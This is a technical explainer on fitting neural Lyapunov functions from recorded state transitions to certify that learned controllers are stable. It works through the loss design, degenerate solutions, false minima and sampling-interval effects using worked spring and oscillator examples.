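# Learning Lyapunov functions from sampled transitions to stabilise learned controllers

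## What is a Lyapunov function, and why learn one from data?

A Lyapunov function assigns a number to each state of a system, and behaves like the energy of a machine with friction. It is zero at the state where the system should come to rest, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every motion. If an engineer can find such a function, the system must settle at its target, and this can be shown without solving the equations of motion. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced the method in his 1892 doctoral dissertation, and Kellett (2015), in *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method*, calls it arguably the most widely used way of analysing stability over the past century. The main difficulty has always been finding the function. In recent years researchers have trained neural networks to serve as Lyapunov functions, in some cases using only recorded motion.

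### States, controllers and stability

A system's *state* is the list of numbers that determines how it will move next. For a pendulum, these are the angle and the angular velocity. A *controller*, or policy, is a rule that chooses an action, such as a motor torque, based on the current state; here it is usually a neural network. The system and its controller together form the *closed-loop system*. Because the action is a function of the state, the next state depends only on the current state and any noise. In continuous time, the closed-loop system has the form dx/dt = f(x), where f(x) is the rate of change of the state at x. In discrete time, a map F takes each state x to the next state F(x).

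An *equilibrium* is a state at which the closed-loop system stays if it starts there. By convention, the target equilibrium is at the origin, so f(0) = 0. The survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) lists several senses in which an equilibrium can be stable. The origin is *stable* in Lyapunov's sense if, for every distance ε, there is a distance δ such that any motion starting within δ of the origin stays within ε of it. The hanging position of a frictionless pendulum is stable in this sense, even though the pendulum swings for ever once disturbed. The origin is *asymptotically stable* if, in addition, motions that start near it converge to it.

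The *region of attraction* is the set of all starting states from which the system converges to the target. For most machines, it is much smaller than the whole state space. *Underactuated Robotics*, Tedrake's MIT course notes (2024), gives the one-dimensional example dx/dt = −x + x³. Between −1 and 1, the linear term dominates and the state converges to zero. Beyond those points, the cubic term dominates and the state diverges.

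### The conditions, and why they work

Let V be a continuously differentiable function on some region D around the origin. It is a Lyapunov function for asymptotic stability if

- V(0) = 0,
- V(x) > 0 at every other state x in D,
- ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0 at every state x in D other than the origin.

The quantity in the last line is the *Lie derivative* of V, the gradient of V times the velocity. By the chain rule, it equals the rate at which V changes as the motion passes through x. It depends only on x, so the method doesn't require solving the equations.

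For discrete time, *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2018) gives the matching condition that each step must lower V, or V(F(x)) − V(x) < 0. This condition contains no derivative, so V may have corners, provided it does not change arbitrarily fast.

The proof uses *sublevel sets*, the sets of states at which V is at most some value c. Suppose such a set is bounded and lies inside D. Then any motion that starts in the set stays in it. To leave, a continuous motion would have to cross the boundary, where V = c, with V increasing, but V decreases there. A discrete motion can jump over a boundary without landing on it, but its next state has a lower V than the current one and so is also in the set. Stability follows because, given ε, we can choose c small enough that the sublevel set fits inside the ball of radius ε, then choose δ small enough that the ball of radius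 δ fits inside the sublevel set.

The state also converges to the origin. V decreases along a motion and cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit. If that limit were positive, the state would stay forever in a closed, bounded set that excludes the origin. The Lie derivative would have a negative maximum, −m, on that set. V would then fall by at least m per unit of time and eventually become negative, which is impossible. So the limit is zero, and V is zero only at the origin.

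A trajectory can leave D while V is still decreasing, and the conditions guarantee nothing outside D, so only a bounded sublevel set of V that fits inside D is certified as part of the region of attraction. In Tedrake's cubic example, V = ½x² has Lie derivative −x² + x⁴, which is negative for 0 < |x| < 1. The sublevel sets V ≤ c with c < ½ together fill the interval −1 < x < 1, which is the entire region of attraction. A poorly shaped V can give an estimate much smaller than the true region.

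### A mass on a spring

Take a mass on a spring with friction and set every constant to one. With position x₁ and velocity x₂, the equations are

dx₁/dt = x₂  
dx₂/dt = −x₁ − x₂.

The obvious candidate is twice the energy, V = x₁² + x₂². Its Lie derivative, 2x₁·x₂ + 2x₂·(−x₁ − x₂) = −2x₂², is never positive, so the origin is stable. But the strict condition fails because the derivative is zero on the whole line x₂ = 0, where the mass stands still for an instant at the end of a swing and friction removes no energy.

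The mass still comes to rest, which can be shown with LaSalle's invariance principle, which Tedrake applies to the damped pendulum. If V never rises and the motion stays bounded, the state converges to the largest set of states with zero Lie derivative in which the system can remain forever. On the line x₂ = 0, away from the origin, dx₂/dt = −x₁ is not zero, so the state leaves the line immediately. The origin is therefore the only point on the line where the system can remain, and the state converges to it.

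A better V makes the extra argument unnecessary. Write V = p·x₁² + q·x₁x₂ + r·x₂² and require that its Lie derivative be −(x₁² + x₂²). Multiplying out gives −q·x₁² + (2p − q − 2r)·x₁x₂ + (q − 2r)·x₂², and matching terms gives q = 1, r = 1 and p = 1.5. So

V = 1.5·x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂², with Lie derivative −(x₁² + x₂²).

This V equals 1.25·x₁² + (x₂ + ½x₁)², so it is positive away from the origin, and its sublevel sets are tilted ellipses, whereas the energy's were discs. Since V is at most about 1.81·(x₁² + x₂²), it shrinks at least as fast as e^(−0.55t). Lyapunov already knew that the same matching of coefficients, written as a matrix equation, works for every asymptotically stable linear system.

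If we require V to decrease strictly at every state, the first V fails the test and the second passes, even though the system is the same. Failing therefore counts against the candidate V, but does not yet show that the system is unstable.

### Existence without a recipe

Does every stable system have a Lyapunov function? Mathematicians call the results on this question *converse theorems*, and by Kellett's account they had settled most of it for ordinary differential equations by the end of the 1950s. In 1949 José Luis Massera proved that, for an asymptotically stable system whose equations do not change with time, the integral

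V(x) = ∫₀^∞ α(|φ(τ, x)|) dτ

is a Lyapunov function. Here φ(τ, x) is the state that the system reaches from x after time τ, and α is a suitably chosen scalar function. It is easy to see why this V falls: as the state moves along its path, the stretch already behind it drops out of the integral. The second V for the spring is this very integral with α(r) = r². It loses x₁² + x₂² per unit of time and ends at zero, so its starting value is the sum of everything it loses.

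The integral is nearly useless for constructing a Lyapunov function, because evaluating it requires the whole future motion from every starting state, which the method was attractive for avoiding. Ahmadi and Parrilo (2013), in *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations*, make the same criticism of converse theorems in general. They also show that deciding asymptotic stability is strongly NP-hard for equations with cubic terms, so no algorithm can do it in time polynomial in the size of the problem unless P = NP. Deciding whether a given ball lies inside the region of attraction is also NP-hard.

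In 1976 Vladimir Arnold asked whether any algorithm could decide stability for polynomial equations, and he came to suspect that none could. *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (2026) proves him right for systems with as few as five state variables, and *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (2026) proves the corresponding result for local and global asymptotic stability at every degree from three upwards. These results concern the worst case. Local stability is still quick to calculate when the linear approximation at the origin has only decaying motions, and searches succeed on many individual systems. But every method of searching for Lyapunov functions must, on some stable systems, either find nothing or run for ever.

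### Searching when the equations are known

The main systematic method for polynomial equations is *sum-of-squares optimisation*. The engineer writes V as a polynomial with unknown coefficients and requires that both V and minus its Lie derivative be sums of squares of polynomials. A sum of squares cannot be negative, so the conditions hold everywhere, with a small margin added to make them strict. Checking whether a polynomial is ever negative is NP-hard even at degree four, but the sum-of-squares version is a convex problem that standard solvers handle efficiently.

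The search can fail even when the system is stable. Ahmadi and Parrilo describe a two-variable system for which it finds nothing at degrees two, four and six, then succeeds at degree eight. The system dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y converges from every starting point but has no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree. While y is above 1, x grows, and by the time y has fallen to 1, x has grown by a factor exponential in the starting value of y. No polynomial V can be large enough at the start of every such path to decrease all the way along it. Ahmadi and Parrilo conjectured that stable systems whose terms all have the same degree would always have a polynomial Lyapunov function, but *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field* (2026) disproves this. Tedrake nevertheless finds the method surprisingly effective in practice, probably because a system with one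 Lyapunov function has many others close to it. However, the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of variables and the degree, and the problem stops being convex once the search covers the controller as well as V.

Another approach is to guess V and then check it with an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula, here one about real numbers, has a solution. The formula is the negation of the Lyapunov conditions, so a solution is a state at which V is not positive or does not fall. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) introduced neural networks to this approach. Its *learner* adjusts a network for V, together with the controller, to reduce a penalty on violations at sampled states. Its *falsifier*, the solver dReal, then searches the whole region for a violation. Any violating state it returns joins the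 training samples, and the loop repeats until the falsifier finds none. The solver may report a false violation within a set tolerance, but it never misses a real one, so finding none proves that V satisfies the conditions throughout the region.

For an inverted pendulum, the learned V was valid out to a distance of 6 from the upright state, while a sum-of-squares V covered an ellipse with diameters of 1.75 and 1.2. The proof excludes a tiny ball around the origin, where rounding errors would make the solver unreliable, so strictly it shows only that the motion ends up near the target. Falsification took about 760 times as long for a two-link robot with four state variables as for the pendulum with two. For the larger examples, Chang and colleagues had to relax the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in the solver.

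### When there is nothing to write down

All of these tools take a formula for f as their input. *Learning Stability Certificates from Data* (Boffi, Tu and colleagues, 2020) argues that modern robotics often lacks one. Engineers model their machines with physics simulators, which compute the next state but don't supply an expression that a solver could manipulate. When a robot's foot strikes the ground, its velocity jumps, and a single smooth f no longer describes the motion. Using a deep network as the controller also makes f non-polynomial, even if the machine's own equations are polynomial. This rules out sum-of-squares methods in their plain form and gives an SMT solver a far larger formula to search. (The controllers in *Neural Lyapunov Control* were almost always linear.) An alternative is to fit a model of the dynamics first and find a V for the model, but the proof then applies to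 the model, and errors in the model can make it invalid for the machine.

Good performance does not guarantee that a controller is stable. Neural controllers usually come from reinforcement learning, which adjusts them to collect as much reward as possible. Chang and Gao (2021) argue in *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics* that stability is a property of the system regardless of the reward, and that rewards are often designed for other goals. A controller that keeps a pole wobbling within a degree of upright may collect nearly all the available reward and never converge. Optimisation does produce a Lyapunov function in one case, though few practical rewards have the required form. If a controller minimises total future cost without discounting, and the cost is positive everywhere except at the target, then the remaining cost is itself a Lyapunov function,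 because it falls at exactly the rate at which the system incurs cost. The second V in the spring example is this remaining cost when the cost is squared distance from the target.

Stability also differs from safety, which here means staying out of forbidden states. If the mass on the spring is released from rest at x₁ = 1, it overshoots to about −0.16 before it settles, so it would hit a wall at −0.1. Sublevel sets can rule this out for some starting states. The value of 1.5·x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² is at least 0.0125 at every state on the wall, so a motion that starts below that value never gets there. A system can also be safe without being stable, like a drone that circles forever outside a no-fly zone. Engineers who care only about avoidance use a *barrier function*, which keeps the state on one side of a boundary and doesn't require convergence.

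A simulator or a real machine can always supply recorded *transitions*, which are pairs of consecutive states (s, s′) one time step Δt apart. For any candidate V, the difference quotient (V(s′) − V(s))/Δt approximates the Lie derivative at s without a formula for f. Chang and Gao train their Lyapunov functions using only this quotient, without access to the true dynamics.

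## How is a Lyapunov function fitted from pairs of consecutive states?

A neural network takes a state x and returns a single number, V(x). Its weights start at random values, and training adjusts them to reduce a loss, which here is the average penalty for breaking the Lyapunov conditions at recorded states. Ordinary regression would need the correct value of V at every training state, and those values are unknown. The penalty can be computed without them because it depends only on the sign of V and on whether V rises or falls from one state to the next.

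### The Lyapunov risk

Chang and colleagues defined this loss for systems with known equations and named it the *Lyapunov risk*. For N sampled states s₁, …, s_N it is

R = (1/N) Σᵢ [ max(0, −V(sᵢ)) + max(0, ∇V(sᵢ) · f(sᵢ)) ] + V(0)².

The first penalty is zero wherever V is positive and grows as V drops further below zero. The second equals the rate at which V rises, or zero if V falls. The last term is zero only if V is zero at the target. Meeting a condition by a wide margin does not improve the score, so a V that falls quickly scores the same as one that barely falls.

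The three terms have different units. The first is in units of V, the second in V per unit of time and the third in V squared. Switching from seconds to milliseconds shrinks the second term a thousandfold relative to the first, although the system is the same. The terms therefore need weights, and Gaby, Zhang and Ye (2021) argue in *Lyapunov-Net* that choosing them takes an experienced user.

### Replacing the Lie derivative

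When f is unknown, nobody can compute the second penalty. Chang and Gao replace the Lie derivative with the difference quotient of a transition (s, s′), which gives the *sampled Lyapunov risk*:

R_Δt = (1/N) Σᵢ [ max(0, −V(sᵢ)) + max(0, (V(s′ᵢ) − V(sᵢ))/Δt) ] + V(0)².

The equations of motion have dropped out. All that remains is the value of V at recorded states and at the target.

The mass on a spring again serves as an example, with V = 1.5·x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² and Δt = 0.1. The mass starts at (0, 1), passing through its rest position at speed 1, and one step later is at about (0.095, 0.900). V drops from 1 to 0.909, so the difference quotient is −0.906, while the Lie derivative at (0, 1) is −1. They differ because the quotient averages the rate over the whole step, and V is falling more slowly by the end of it. Both are negative, so the penalty is zero whichever one is used.

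### One round of training

Chang and Gao's training loop runs the controller and stores every transition in a buffer. It then draws a batch of transitions, evaluates V at the first state s and the next state s′ of each, computes the sampled Lyapunov risk, and takes a small gradient step on the weights of V to reduce that risk. On a transition where V rises, this step tends to raise V at s and lower it at s′. Transitions on which V already falls contribute nothing to the second penalty.

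The family V = p·x₁² + x₂² has only one adjustable weight, p, so it can be trained by hand. Training starts from p = 3. In one time step of 0.1, the spring moves from (1, 1) to about (1.090, 0.805), and V rises from 4 to 4.214. The penalty is this rise divided by the time step, or 2.14. Its slope with respect to p is (1.090² − 1²)/0.1, or about 1.88, so a gradient step with learning rate 0.5 lowers p by 0.94, to 2.06, and the penalty falls to 0.36. A second step lowers p to 1.12. V now falls on this transition, so the penalty and its gradient are both zero.

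The fit is still wrong at p = 1.12, because the Lie derivative, about 0.23·x₁x₂ − 2x₂², is positive in a thin wedge of states where x₂ lies between 0 and 0.12·x₁. Only p = 1, which makes V the energy function, removes the wedge completely. V rises on transitions that start in about 3% of directions from the origin, so a batch of a hundred transitions in random directions would probably include a few of these and push p closer to 1.

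The transitions also have to come from the current controller, because changing the controller changes the closed-loop system, and old transitions then describe motions that no longer occur. Chang and Gao's method therefore learns V from the current controller's behaviour, which they concede is an inefficient use of data. Gill and Constantiescu (2025), in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, reuse old data by making the action a second input to V. Their difference quotient is (V(s′, π(s′)) − V(s, a))/Δt, where a is the recorded action and π(s′) is the action the current controller would choose at s′. Averaging V(s, a) over the current controller's actions gives a function of the state alone.

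### Zero loss without a Lyapunov function

Every true Lyapunov function has zero Lyapunov risk, however many samples there are and wherever they lie. It also has zero sampled risk if the states are recorded exactly and the system stays in the region where V is valid throughout each step, because a function that decreases along every motion is lower at the end of a step than at the start.

A function with zero loss is not necessarily a Lyapunov function. The function V = 0 is never negative, never rises and is zero at the target, so its loss is zero on any system, including dx/dt = x, whose nonzero solutions move away from the origin. Scaling V down also lowers the loss. Multiplying the bad function with p = 3 by 0.001 reduces its penalty at (1, 1) from 2.14 to 0.002, but the function still rises in the same places. The size of the loss therefore means little until the scale of V is fixed.

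The loss as Chang and Gao write it does not exclude V = 0. Gradient descent from a random start could end there, but it need not, because it stops at the first function that satisfies all the sampled conditions. Chang and colleagues had an optional term, meant to enlarge the region of attraction, that rewards higher values of V at the samples and so also discourages V from shrinking towards zero. Tu (2026), in *Universal Construction of Generalized Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, adds a term specifically to rule out constant solutions. This term ties the curvature of V to the rate at which the known flow compresses or expands volume.

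### Requiring a minimum rate of fall

A simple fix is to require V to fall at some minimum rate. Gill and Constantiescu change the second penalty to max(0, (V(s′) − V(s))/Δt + μ), where μ is a positive constant. V = 0 now incurs a penalty of μ on every transition. This requirement also sets the scale of V, since a V that meets it must fall by at least μT over any motion lasting time T.

A constant margin is too strict near the target. At the target the system stands still, so V cannot fall and the penalty is μ. Gill and Constantiescu acknowledge this and suggest training with the margin, then checking the result without it. But the problem also occurs away from the target. The mass on the spring approaches rest without reaching it in finite time, and if V kept falling by μ per unit of time, it would become negative. So on every trajectory V must eventually fall more slowly than the margin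 requires. The same holds for any system whose velocity changes at a bounded rate from one state to the next.

A margin that shrinks towards the target avoids the contradiction. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses a small constant times the squared distance from the target, after rescaling the state variables to a common range. With a constant of 1, the spring's V meets this margin with equality, because its Lie derivative is −(x₁² + x₂²). It narrowly fails when measured on transitions. At (0, 1) the quotient is −0.906, so adding the margin of 1 leaves a penalty of 0.094. The constant therefore has to be small enough to allow for the error from the time step. Gaby and colleagues make the margin proportional to the distance itself. That suits their V, which has a sharp point at the target, but a smooth V is too flat there to satisfy it.

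Boffi and colleagues require V to fall at a rate of at least γV, using the penalty max(0, ∇V · dx/dt + γV) with γ = 0.01. If the penalty is zero everywhere, V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−γt). γ cannot be set too high. The spring's distance from rest shrinks like e^(−t/2), so no V comparable to squared distance can shrink faster than e^(−t), and any γ above 1 leaves a penalty that training cannot remove. A margin proportional to V also does not rule out the solution V = 0, because the margin is then zero too, so they exclude that solution in another way.

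### Building the conditions into V

Their candidate has the form

V(x) = xᵀ(L(x)L(x)ᵀ + I)x,

where the network outputs the matrix L(x) and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying out gives ‖L(x)ᵀx‖² + ‖x‖². Whatever the weights, V is zero at the origin and at least ‖x‖² everywhere else. The first and last terms of the Lyapunov risk are then always zero, and V cannot shrink away.

Because of the lower bound, the value of V also limits how far the state can be from the target. Boffi and colleagues fitted such a V to a simulated four-legged robot recovering from a push. Because the robot's velocity jumps when a foot lands, they required V(s′) ≤ 0.945·V(s) + 0.025 on each transition instead of using a rate of change. The 0.025 was necessary because the controller left the robot slightly off its standing position. If the condition held everywhere, V would settle at or below 0.025/(1 − 0.945), about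 0.45, and the state would end up within about 0.67 of the target.

Other forms also make V zero at the origin and positive everywhere else. Gaby and colleagues take any network φ and set V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(0)| + α‖x‖, where α is a small positive constant. Richards and colleagues use V(x) = ‖φ(x)‖² and build φ from layers that send only the zero vector to zero, so no layer can be narrower than the one before it. Because multiplying V by a positive constant doesn't change the states from which it decreases, they also fix the level that should mark the edge of the safe region and train only the shape of V.

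A simpler choice is V = xᵀLLᵀx, where L is a triangular matrix with positive diagonal entries. *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control* (2025) describes a network that produces L and gives an example trained on ten trajectories. The diagonal entries can still shrink towards zero, so this form needs a margin as well. *The First Open-Source Framework for Learning Stability Certificates from Data* (2025) combines this form with a small constant margin.

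Normalisation removes the benefit of shrinking without restricting the size of V. Pauli and Barreau (2026), in *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates*, divide the gradient of V by its own length and penalise

max(0, (∇V/‖∇V‖) · f + ω(x))²,

where ω(x) is a required rate that stays above a fixed positive bound away from the target. Multiplying V by 0.001 leaves ∇V/‖∇V‖ unchanged, and so the penalty is unchanged too. Pauli and Barreau assume that f is known. The division also fails wherever the gradient is zero, so V must have no flat points away from the target.

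### False minima

A V that is positive by construction can still have local minima away from the equilibrium. The gradient is zero at these minima, so the Lie derivative is zero whatever the velocity, and the strict condition that it be negative fails. The plain penalty doesn't detect this because it is positive only when V increases.

*PolarNet* (Zhong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a dip can cause training to get stuck. In its example, V = x² + sin²(πx), which for positive x has a peak at P ≈ 0.56 and a dip at Q ≈ 0.90. The system is dx/dt = u − x(x − P)(x − Q), where u is the controller's action. If the learned controller outputs u = 0 for all positive x, every state that starts above P moves to Q and stays there, so it never reaches the target. Yet every sampled penalty for positive x is zero, because V falls along all of these motions. The example works only for positive x,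 since this V rises in places for negative x. Joint training makes the problem worse because the loss pushes the controller to move the state downhill on V, including into the dips.

A margin helps, since states near a dip then incur a penalty again. So does a deliberate search for violating states. Zhong and colleagues argue that these measures reduce the problem without eliminating it, and they propose a network that cannot have a false minimum. In PolarNet,

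V(x) = ‖Ψ(x)‖²,

where Ψ is a smooth map with a smooth inverse and Ψ(0) = 0. The gradient of V is 2J(x)ᵀΨ(x), with J the matrix of partial derivatives of Ψ. Since J is always invertible, the gradient is zero only where Ψ is zero, which is at the target. Ψ consists of a stack of layers, each of which leaves half of the coordinates alone and uses them to compute a positive scale factor and a shift for the others. Subtracting the shift and dividing by the factor undoes the layer, so the whole stack is invertible.

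In principle, this restriction excludes no stable system of the usual kind. Zhong and colleagues prove that every asymptotically stable equilibrium of a continuous-time system with locally Lipschitz equations has a Lyapunov function with a single stationary point. They also prove that any such function can take the form ‖Ψ(x)‖² if its minimum curves upwards in every direction. To test PolarNet, they designed a two-variable system that provokes the failure. An existing method with its original network learned a V with several dips, and simulated trajectories went down into them instead of reaching the target. When they substituted PolarNet and kept the other settings, the learned controller stabilised the system throughout the training region. The experiment shows that the failure can happen, but not how common it is on ordinary machines.

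The scale factors in PolarNet's Ψ can all become small, so the scale of V isn't fixed and training still needs a margin or a normalised loss. Pauli and Barreau use V(x) = ‖G(x) − G(0)‖², where G can stretch or compress distances only within preset limits. V therefore lies between two fixed multiples of ‖x‖², which limits its scale, and its only stationary point is the target. Neither design helps if the controller creates a second equilibrium. The velocity is zero there, so the Lie derivative of every V is also zero, and only changing the controller can fix the problem.

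### A free network or a constrained one?

Despite these hazards, Chang and Gao leave V unconstrained. They use a generic network with random initial weights, and report that this helped because V could take shapes that enforce stability better. They compare their method with the Lyapunov actor-critic, an earlier method that trains a positive-definite network on accumulated costs. On an inverted pendulum, the unconstrained V had a sublevel set in which it rose at only a few scattered states. The actor-critic's V fell over a larger part of the state space, but it had more violations near the origin, and its level sets were so large that it was harder to find one that traps the motion.

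These results don't isolate the effect of the constraint, because the two functions also differ in what they were trained on and belong to different controllers. Chang and Gao also tried a fixed quadratic V, taken from a linear design, on their own neural controller, and it failed. That is good evidence against rigid shapes, but a positive form can be flexible. Gaby and colleagues place no restrictions on the network φ inside their V, and prove that the form can approximate a broad class of Lyapunov functions. However, they say Richards and colleagues' construction can make V grow excessively fast with distance.

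A flexible constrained form therefore seems the better default. It rules out V = 0 by construction and leaves only one penalty, so there are no penalty weights to balance. An unconstrained network also needs more checking after fitting, since V can be positive at every sample but negative between samples.

### Fitting a model first

All of this can also be done on a model of the machine. Hu and colleagues assume that the velocity is an unknown matrix times a known list of functions of the state and action, such as x₁, sin x₁ and u. The list may include irrelevant functions. If there are at least as many measurements as functions, and the measurements are varied enough, a standard matrix formula recovers the matrix, and the result is exact if the data are exact. V and the controller are then trained on the model, which can be used to compute a Lie derivative at any state. If the measurements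 contain errors of bounded size, Hu and colleagues require the Lyapunov conditions to hold for every model consistent with the data.

When the form of the equations is known, this indirect route can need far less data. If the mass on the spring is known to obey linear equations, two exact transitions, (1, 0) to (0.995, −0.095) and (0, 1) to (0.095, 0.900), are enough to determine where every other state goes in one step. The discrete-time Lyapunov equation then gives a V without any training.

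Direct fitting needs no list of functions, and Boffi and colleagues favour it because it avoids the intermediate step. Its weakness is that the recorded transitions are the only evidence about V. To test V at another state, an engineer has to bring the machine there, or reset a simulator to it, and record the next state.

### Which states count

The Lyapunov conditions apply to every state in a region, so the natural objective is to minimise the largest penalty in that region. Chang and colleagues first state the problem this way, but they train on the average penalty because the largest is hard to find. The effect of each violation on the loss then depends on how the samples are distributed, so a serious violation in a part of the region that supplies one sample in a thousand barely affects the loss.

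Transitions recorded along trajectories cluster around the target, because a stable system spends most of its time there. After a start at (0, 1), the mass on the spring stays within 0.1 of rest from about t = 4.2, so nearly four fifths of the transitions in a recording 20 time units long start that close. Each of these transitions also has little effect on the fit. With a quadratic V, a violation at distance 0.1 gives one hundredth of the penalty of a violation in the same direction at distance 1. Tu partly evens this out by dividing the velocity by its length, so that slow regions count about as much as fast ones.

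Uniform sampling has the opposite bias. In a box with six state variables, only one sample in 64 falls in the central box half as wide. Gaby and colleagues sample uniformly and accept that V may fail in a small neighbourhood of the target. If it does, V can only be used to show that the system ends up near the target.

How good a fitted V looks also depends on the states used to test it. Boffi and colleagues trained one on 1,000 trajectories of a damped pendulum, with starting angles and velocities between −2 and 2. In the median of 30 trials, their upper bound on the share of new trajectories that violate the condition anywhere was 0.46%. On a uniform grid that extended to velocities of ±4, the median V violated the condition at 1.5% of the points. The grid included states that the pendulum never reaches from the training range of starting states.

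One remedy is to add samples where V fails the Lyapunov conditions, as Chang and colleagues do with the states that their solver finds. Extra samples only help where some V can meet those conditions. Outside the region of attraction, the state may diverge, and a V that is at least ‖x‖² must eventually rise with it. No choice of weights can bring the loss to zero there, and training on those states can make V worse elsewhere. Richards and colleagues avoid this by expanding the sampled region gradually. They start from a sublevel set on which they have verified that V decreases, sample states from a slightly larger one, and simulate each state forward. They penalise a rise in V only for states that end up in the verified set. After retraining V, they verify the largest sublevel set they can and repeat the process.

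## What do the time step, noise and randomness do to the measured rate of change?

The sampled Lyapunov risk uses the difference quotient instead of the Lie derivative, and Chang and Gao note that the two agree in the limit as the time step Δt goes to zero. Real recordings have a finite time step and sensor errors, and the machine or its controller may behave partly at random. Any of these can make the quotient negative where V is rising, or positive where V is falling.

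### The quotient is an average

Suppose first that the measurements are exact and the motion is smooth and free of chance. Integrating the Lie derivative, written V̇ from here on, from one sample to the next gives the total change in V. Dividing by the time step gives

(V(s′) − V(s))/Δt = (1/Δt) ∫₀^Δt V̇(x(τ)) dτ,

where x(τ) is the state a time τ after s. The difference quotient is therefore exactly the time average of the Lie derivative along the path between the two samples.

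If that average is positive, the Lie derivative must be positive somewhere on the path. One measured rise in V therefore disproves the continuous-time condition, although it doesn't show where on the path the condition fails. A measured fall is weaker evidence, because it shows only that V falls somewhere between the samples, and V may rise on the rest of the path.

For a short step, a Taylor expansion shows that the quotient differs from the Lie derivative at s by about (Δt/2)·V̈(s), where V̈ is the second time derivative of V along the motion. For the mass on the spring with V = 1.5·x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂², V̈ = 2x₂². At (0, 1) with Δt = 0.1, the predicted error is 0.1, which would put the quotient at −0.9. The actual value was −0.906. When V decays roughly exponentially, V̈ is positive because the fall keeps slowing down, so the quotient errs on the safe side by understating the rate of fall.

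In *A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery*, Mitrai and Tang (2026) accept this error because representing the exact derivative would need a second formula alongside the one for V, and a larger search. They build an explicit formula for V from operations such as addition and multiplication, and require (V(s′) − V(s))/Δt ≤ −α‖s‖² on every recorded pair. They then check each candidate over the whole domain, which catches any V that decreases only across the recorded pairs.

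### A step that hides every violation

The Taylor estimate fails when the system moves a long way between samples. Consider an oscillator that circles the origin at 10 radians per second with damping 0.1:

dx/dt = −0.1x − 10y  
dy/dt = 10x − 0.1y.

A system that rotates about the origin while its distance from the origin shrinks like e^(−0.1t) is stable. If V = x² + 4y² and the state is recorded every π/10 ≈ 0.314 seconds, the time of half a turn, each step carries (x, y) to about −0.969·(x, y). Since V has the same value at opposite points, it falls by 6% on every transition. The sampled Lyapunov risk is therefore zero, and it stays zero even with a margin of 0.1·V, because the difference quotient is −0.194·V everywhere.

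Yet V is not a Lyapunov function for this system. Its Lie derivative is 60xy − 0.2V, which is positive in almost half of all directions from the origin. At (1, 0.5), V rises at a rate of 29.6 while the quotient is −0.39. A trajectory that starts at (1, 0) has V = 1. A quarter turn later, it passes close to (0, 0.98), where V is about 3.9. After another quarter turn, when the next sample is taken, V has fallen to 0.94.

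Changing the time step would expose the problem, but collecting more data at the same step would not. V nearly quadruples over the transition from (1, 0) when the step is 0.157 seconds, and it rises by 3% when the step is 0.01 seconds. Recording at irregular intervals is an easy way to guard against this kind of coincidence.

### What a fall over each step proves

The oscillator does converge, and V falls over a full step from every state. Doban and Lazar (2016) connect these facts in *Computation of Lyapunov functions for nonlinear differential equations via a Massera-type construction*. They consider a V that lies between two increasing functions of the distance from the origin, and a set of states to which the system returns after each interval of fixed length. They show that the origin is asymptotically stable if, from every state in the set, V falls over that interval by an amount that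 grows with the distance.

The first step of their proof is about the state at whole multiples of the interval, where V shrinks towards zero. Between those times the state can move away from the target, but only by a limited amount, because the velocity is Lipschitz, meaning that the velocities at any two states differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between those states. Since the velocity is zero at the target, these excursions shrink as the state approaches it.

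The trapping argument no longer holds. The set V ≤ 1 is an ellipse that reaches y = 0.5, and in continuous time a true Lyapunov function would keep the motion inside it. But the oscillator starting from (1, 0) swings out to y = 0.98 between samples and would hit a wall at y = 0.6. An engineer therefore can't use the ellipse to rule out a collision, even though every recorded state lies inside it.

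A function that falls over each step can be converted into one that falls continuously. Let W(x) be the integral of V along the motion from x over the next interval. As the state moves, W changes at the rate V(s′) − V(s), the value of V at the end of the interval minus its value at the start, which is negative. Doban and Lazar's construction is based on this idea. For the oscillator, W is within 1% of 0.76·(x² + y²), so its level sets are nearly circles, and they do trap the motion. But computing W requires the path between the samples, which a record of transitions leaves out.

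### Bounding what happens between samples

Another way to recover the continuous-time condition is to require a fall large enough to rule out a rise in between. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, do this for barrier functions, and the same argument works for V. Let M_f be the highest speed in the region and M_V the greatest length of the gradient of V. Let L_f and L_V be Lipschitz constants for the velocity and the gradient. As the state moves, the Lie derivative can change by at most M_V·L_f + M_f·L_V per unit of distance, and in one step the state travels at most M_f·Δt. The Lie derivative therefore varies during a step by at most

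m = Δt · M_f · (M_V·L_f + M_f·L_V).

If the quotient is below −m, then by the averaging identity the Lie derivative is below −m somewhere on the path, so it is negative everywhere on the path. Because the constants for V depend on the trained network, Rickard and colleagues either recompute the margin m during training or bound it in advance for all the weights they allow.

The margin is sound, but it tends to make the test reject good Lyapunov functions as well as bad ones. For the oscillator on the disc of radius 1, with V = x² + 4y² and half-turn steps, m is about 500 and the quotient is never below −0.78, so the test correctly rejects this V. The function x² + y² is a true Lyapunov function with Lie derivative −0.2·(x² + y²), and its margin is 400·Δt. At the edge of the disc, the test accepts it only if the step is shorter than half a millisecond, about 600 times shorter than half a turn.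 The bound allows for the worst possible change in both the speed and the gradient, but these changes largely cancel along the actual motion.

Bounding the second time derivative directly avoids some of this waste. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) does so for a barrier function while the action is held constant. Its bound covers only curvature in the harmful direction, and only over states the system could reach before the next sample. Similarly, if V̈ ≥ −η throughout a recorded transition, V never rises more than ηΔt²/8 above the straight line joining its two recorded values.

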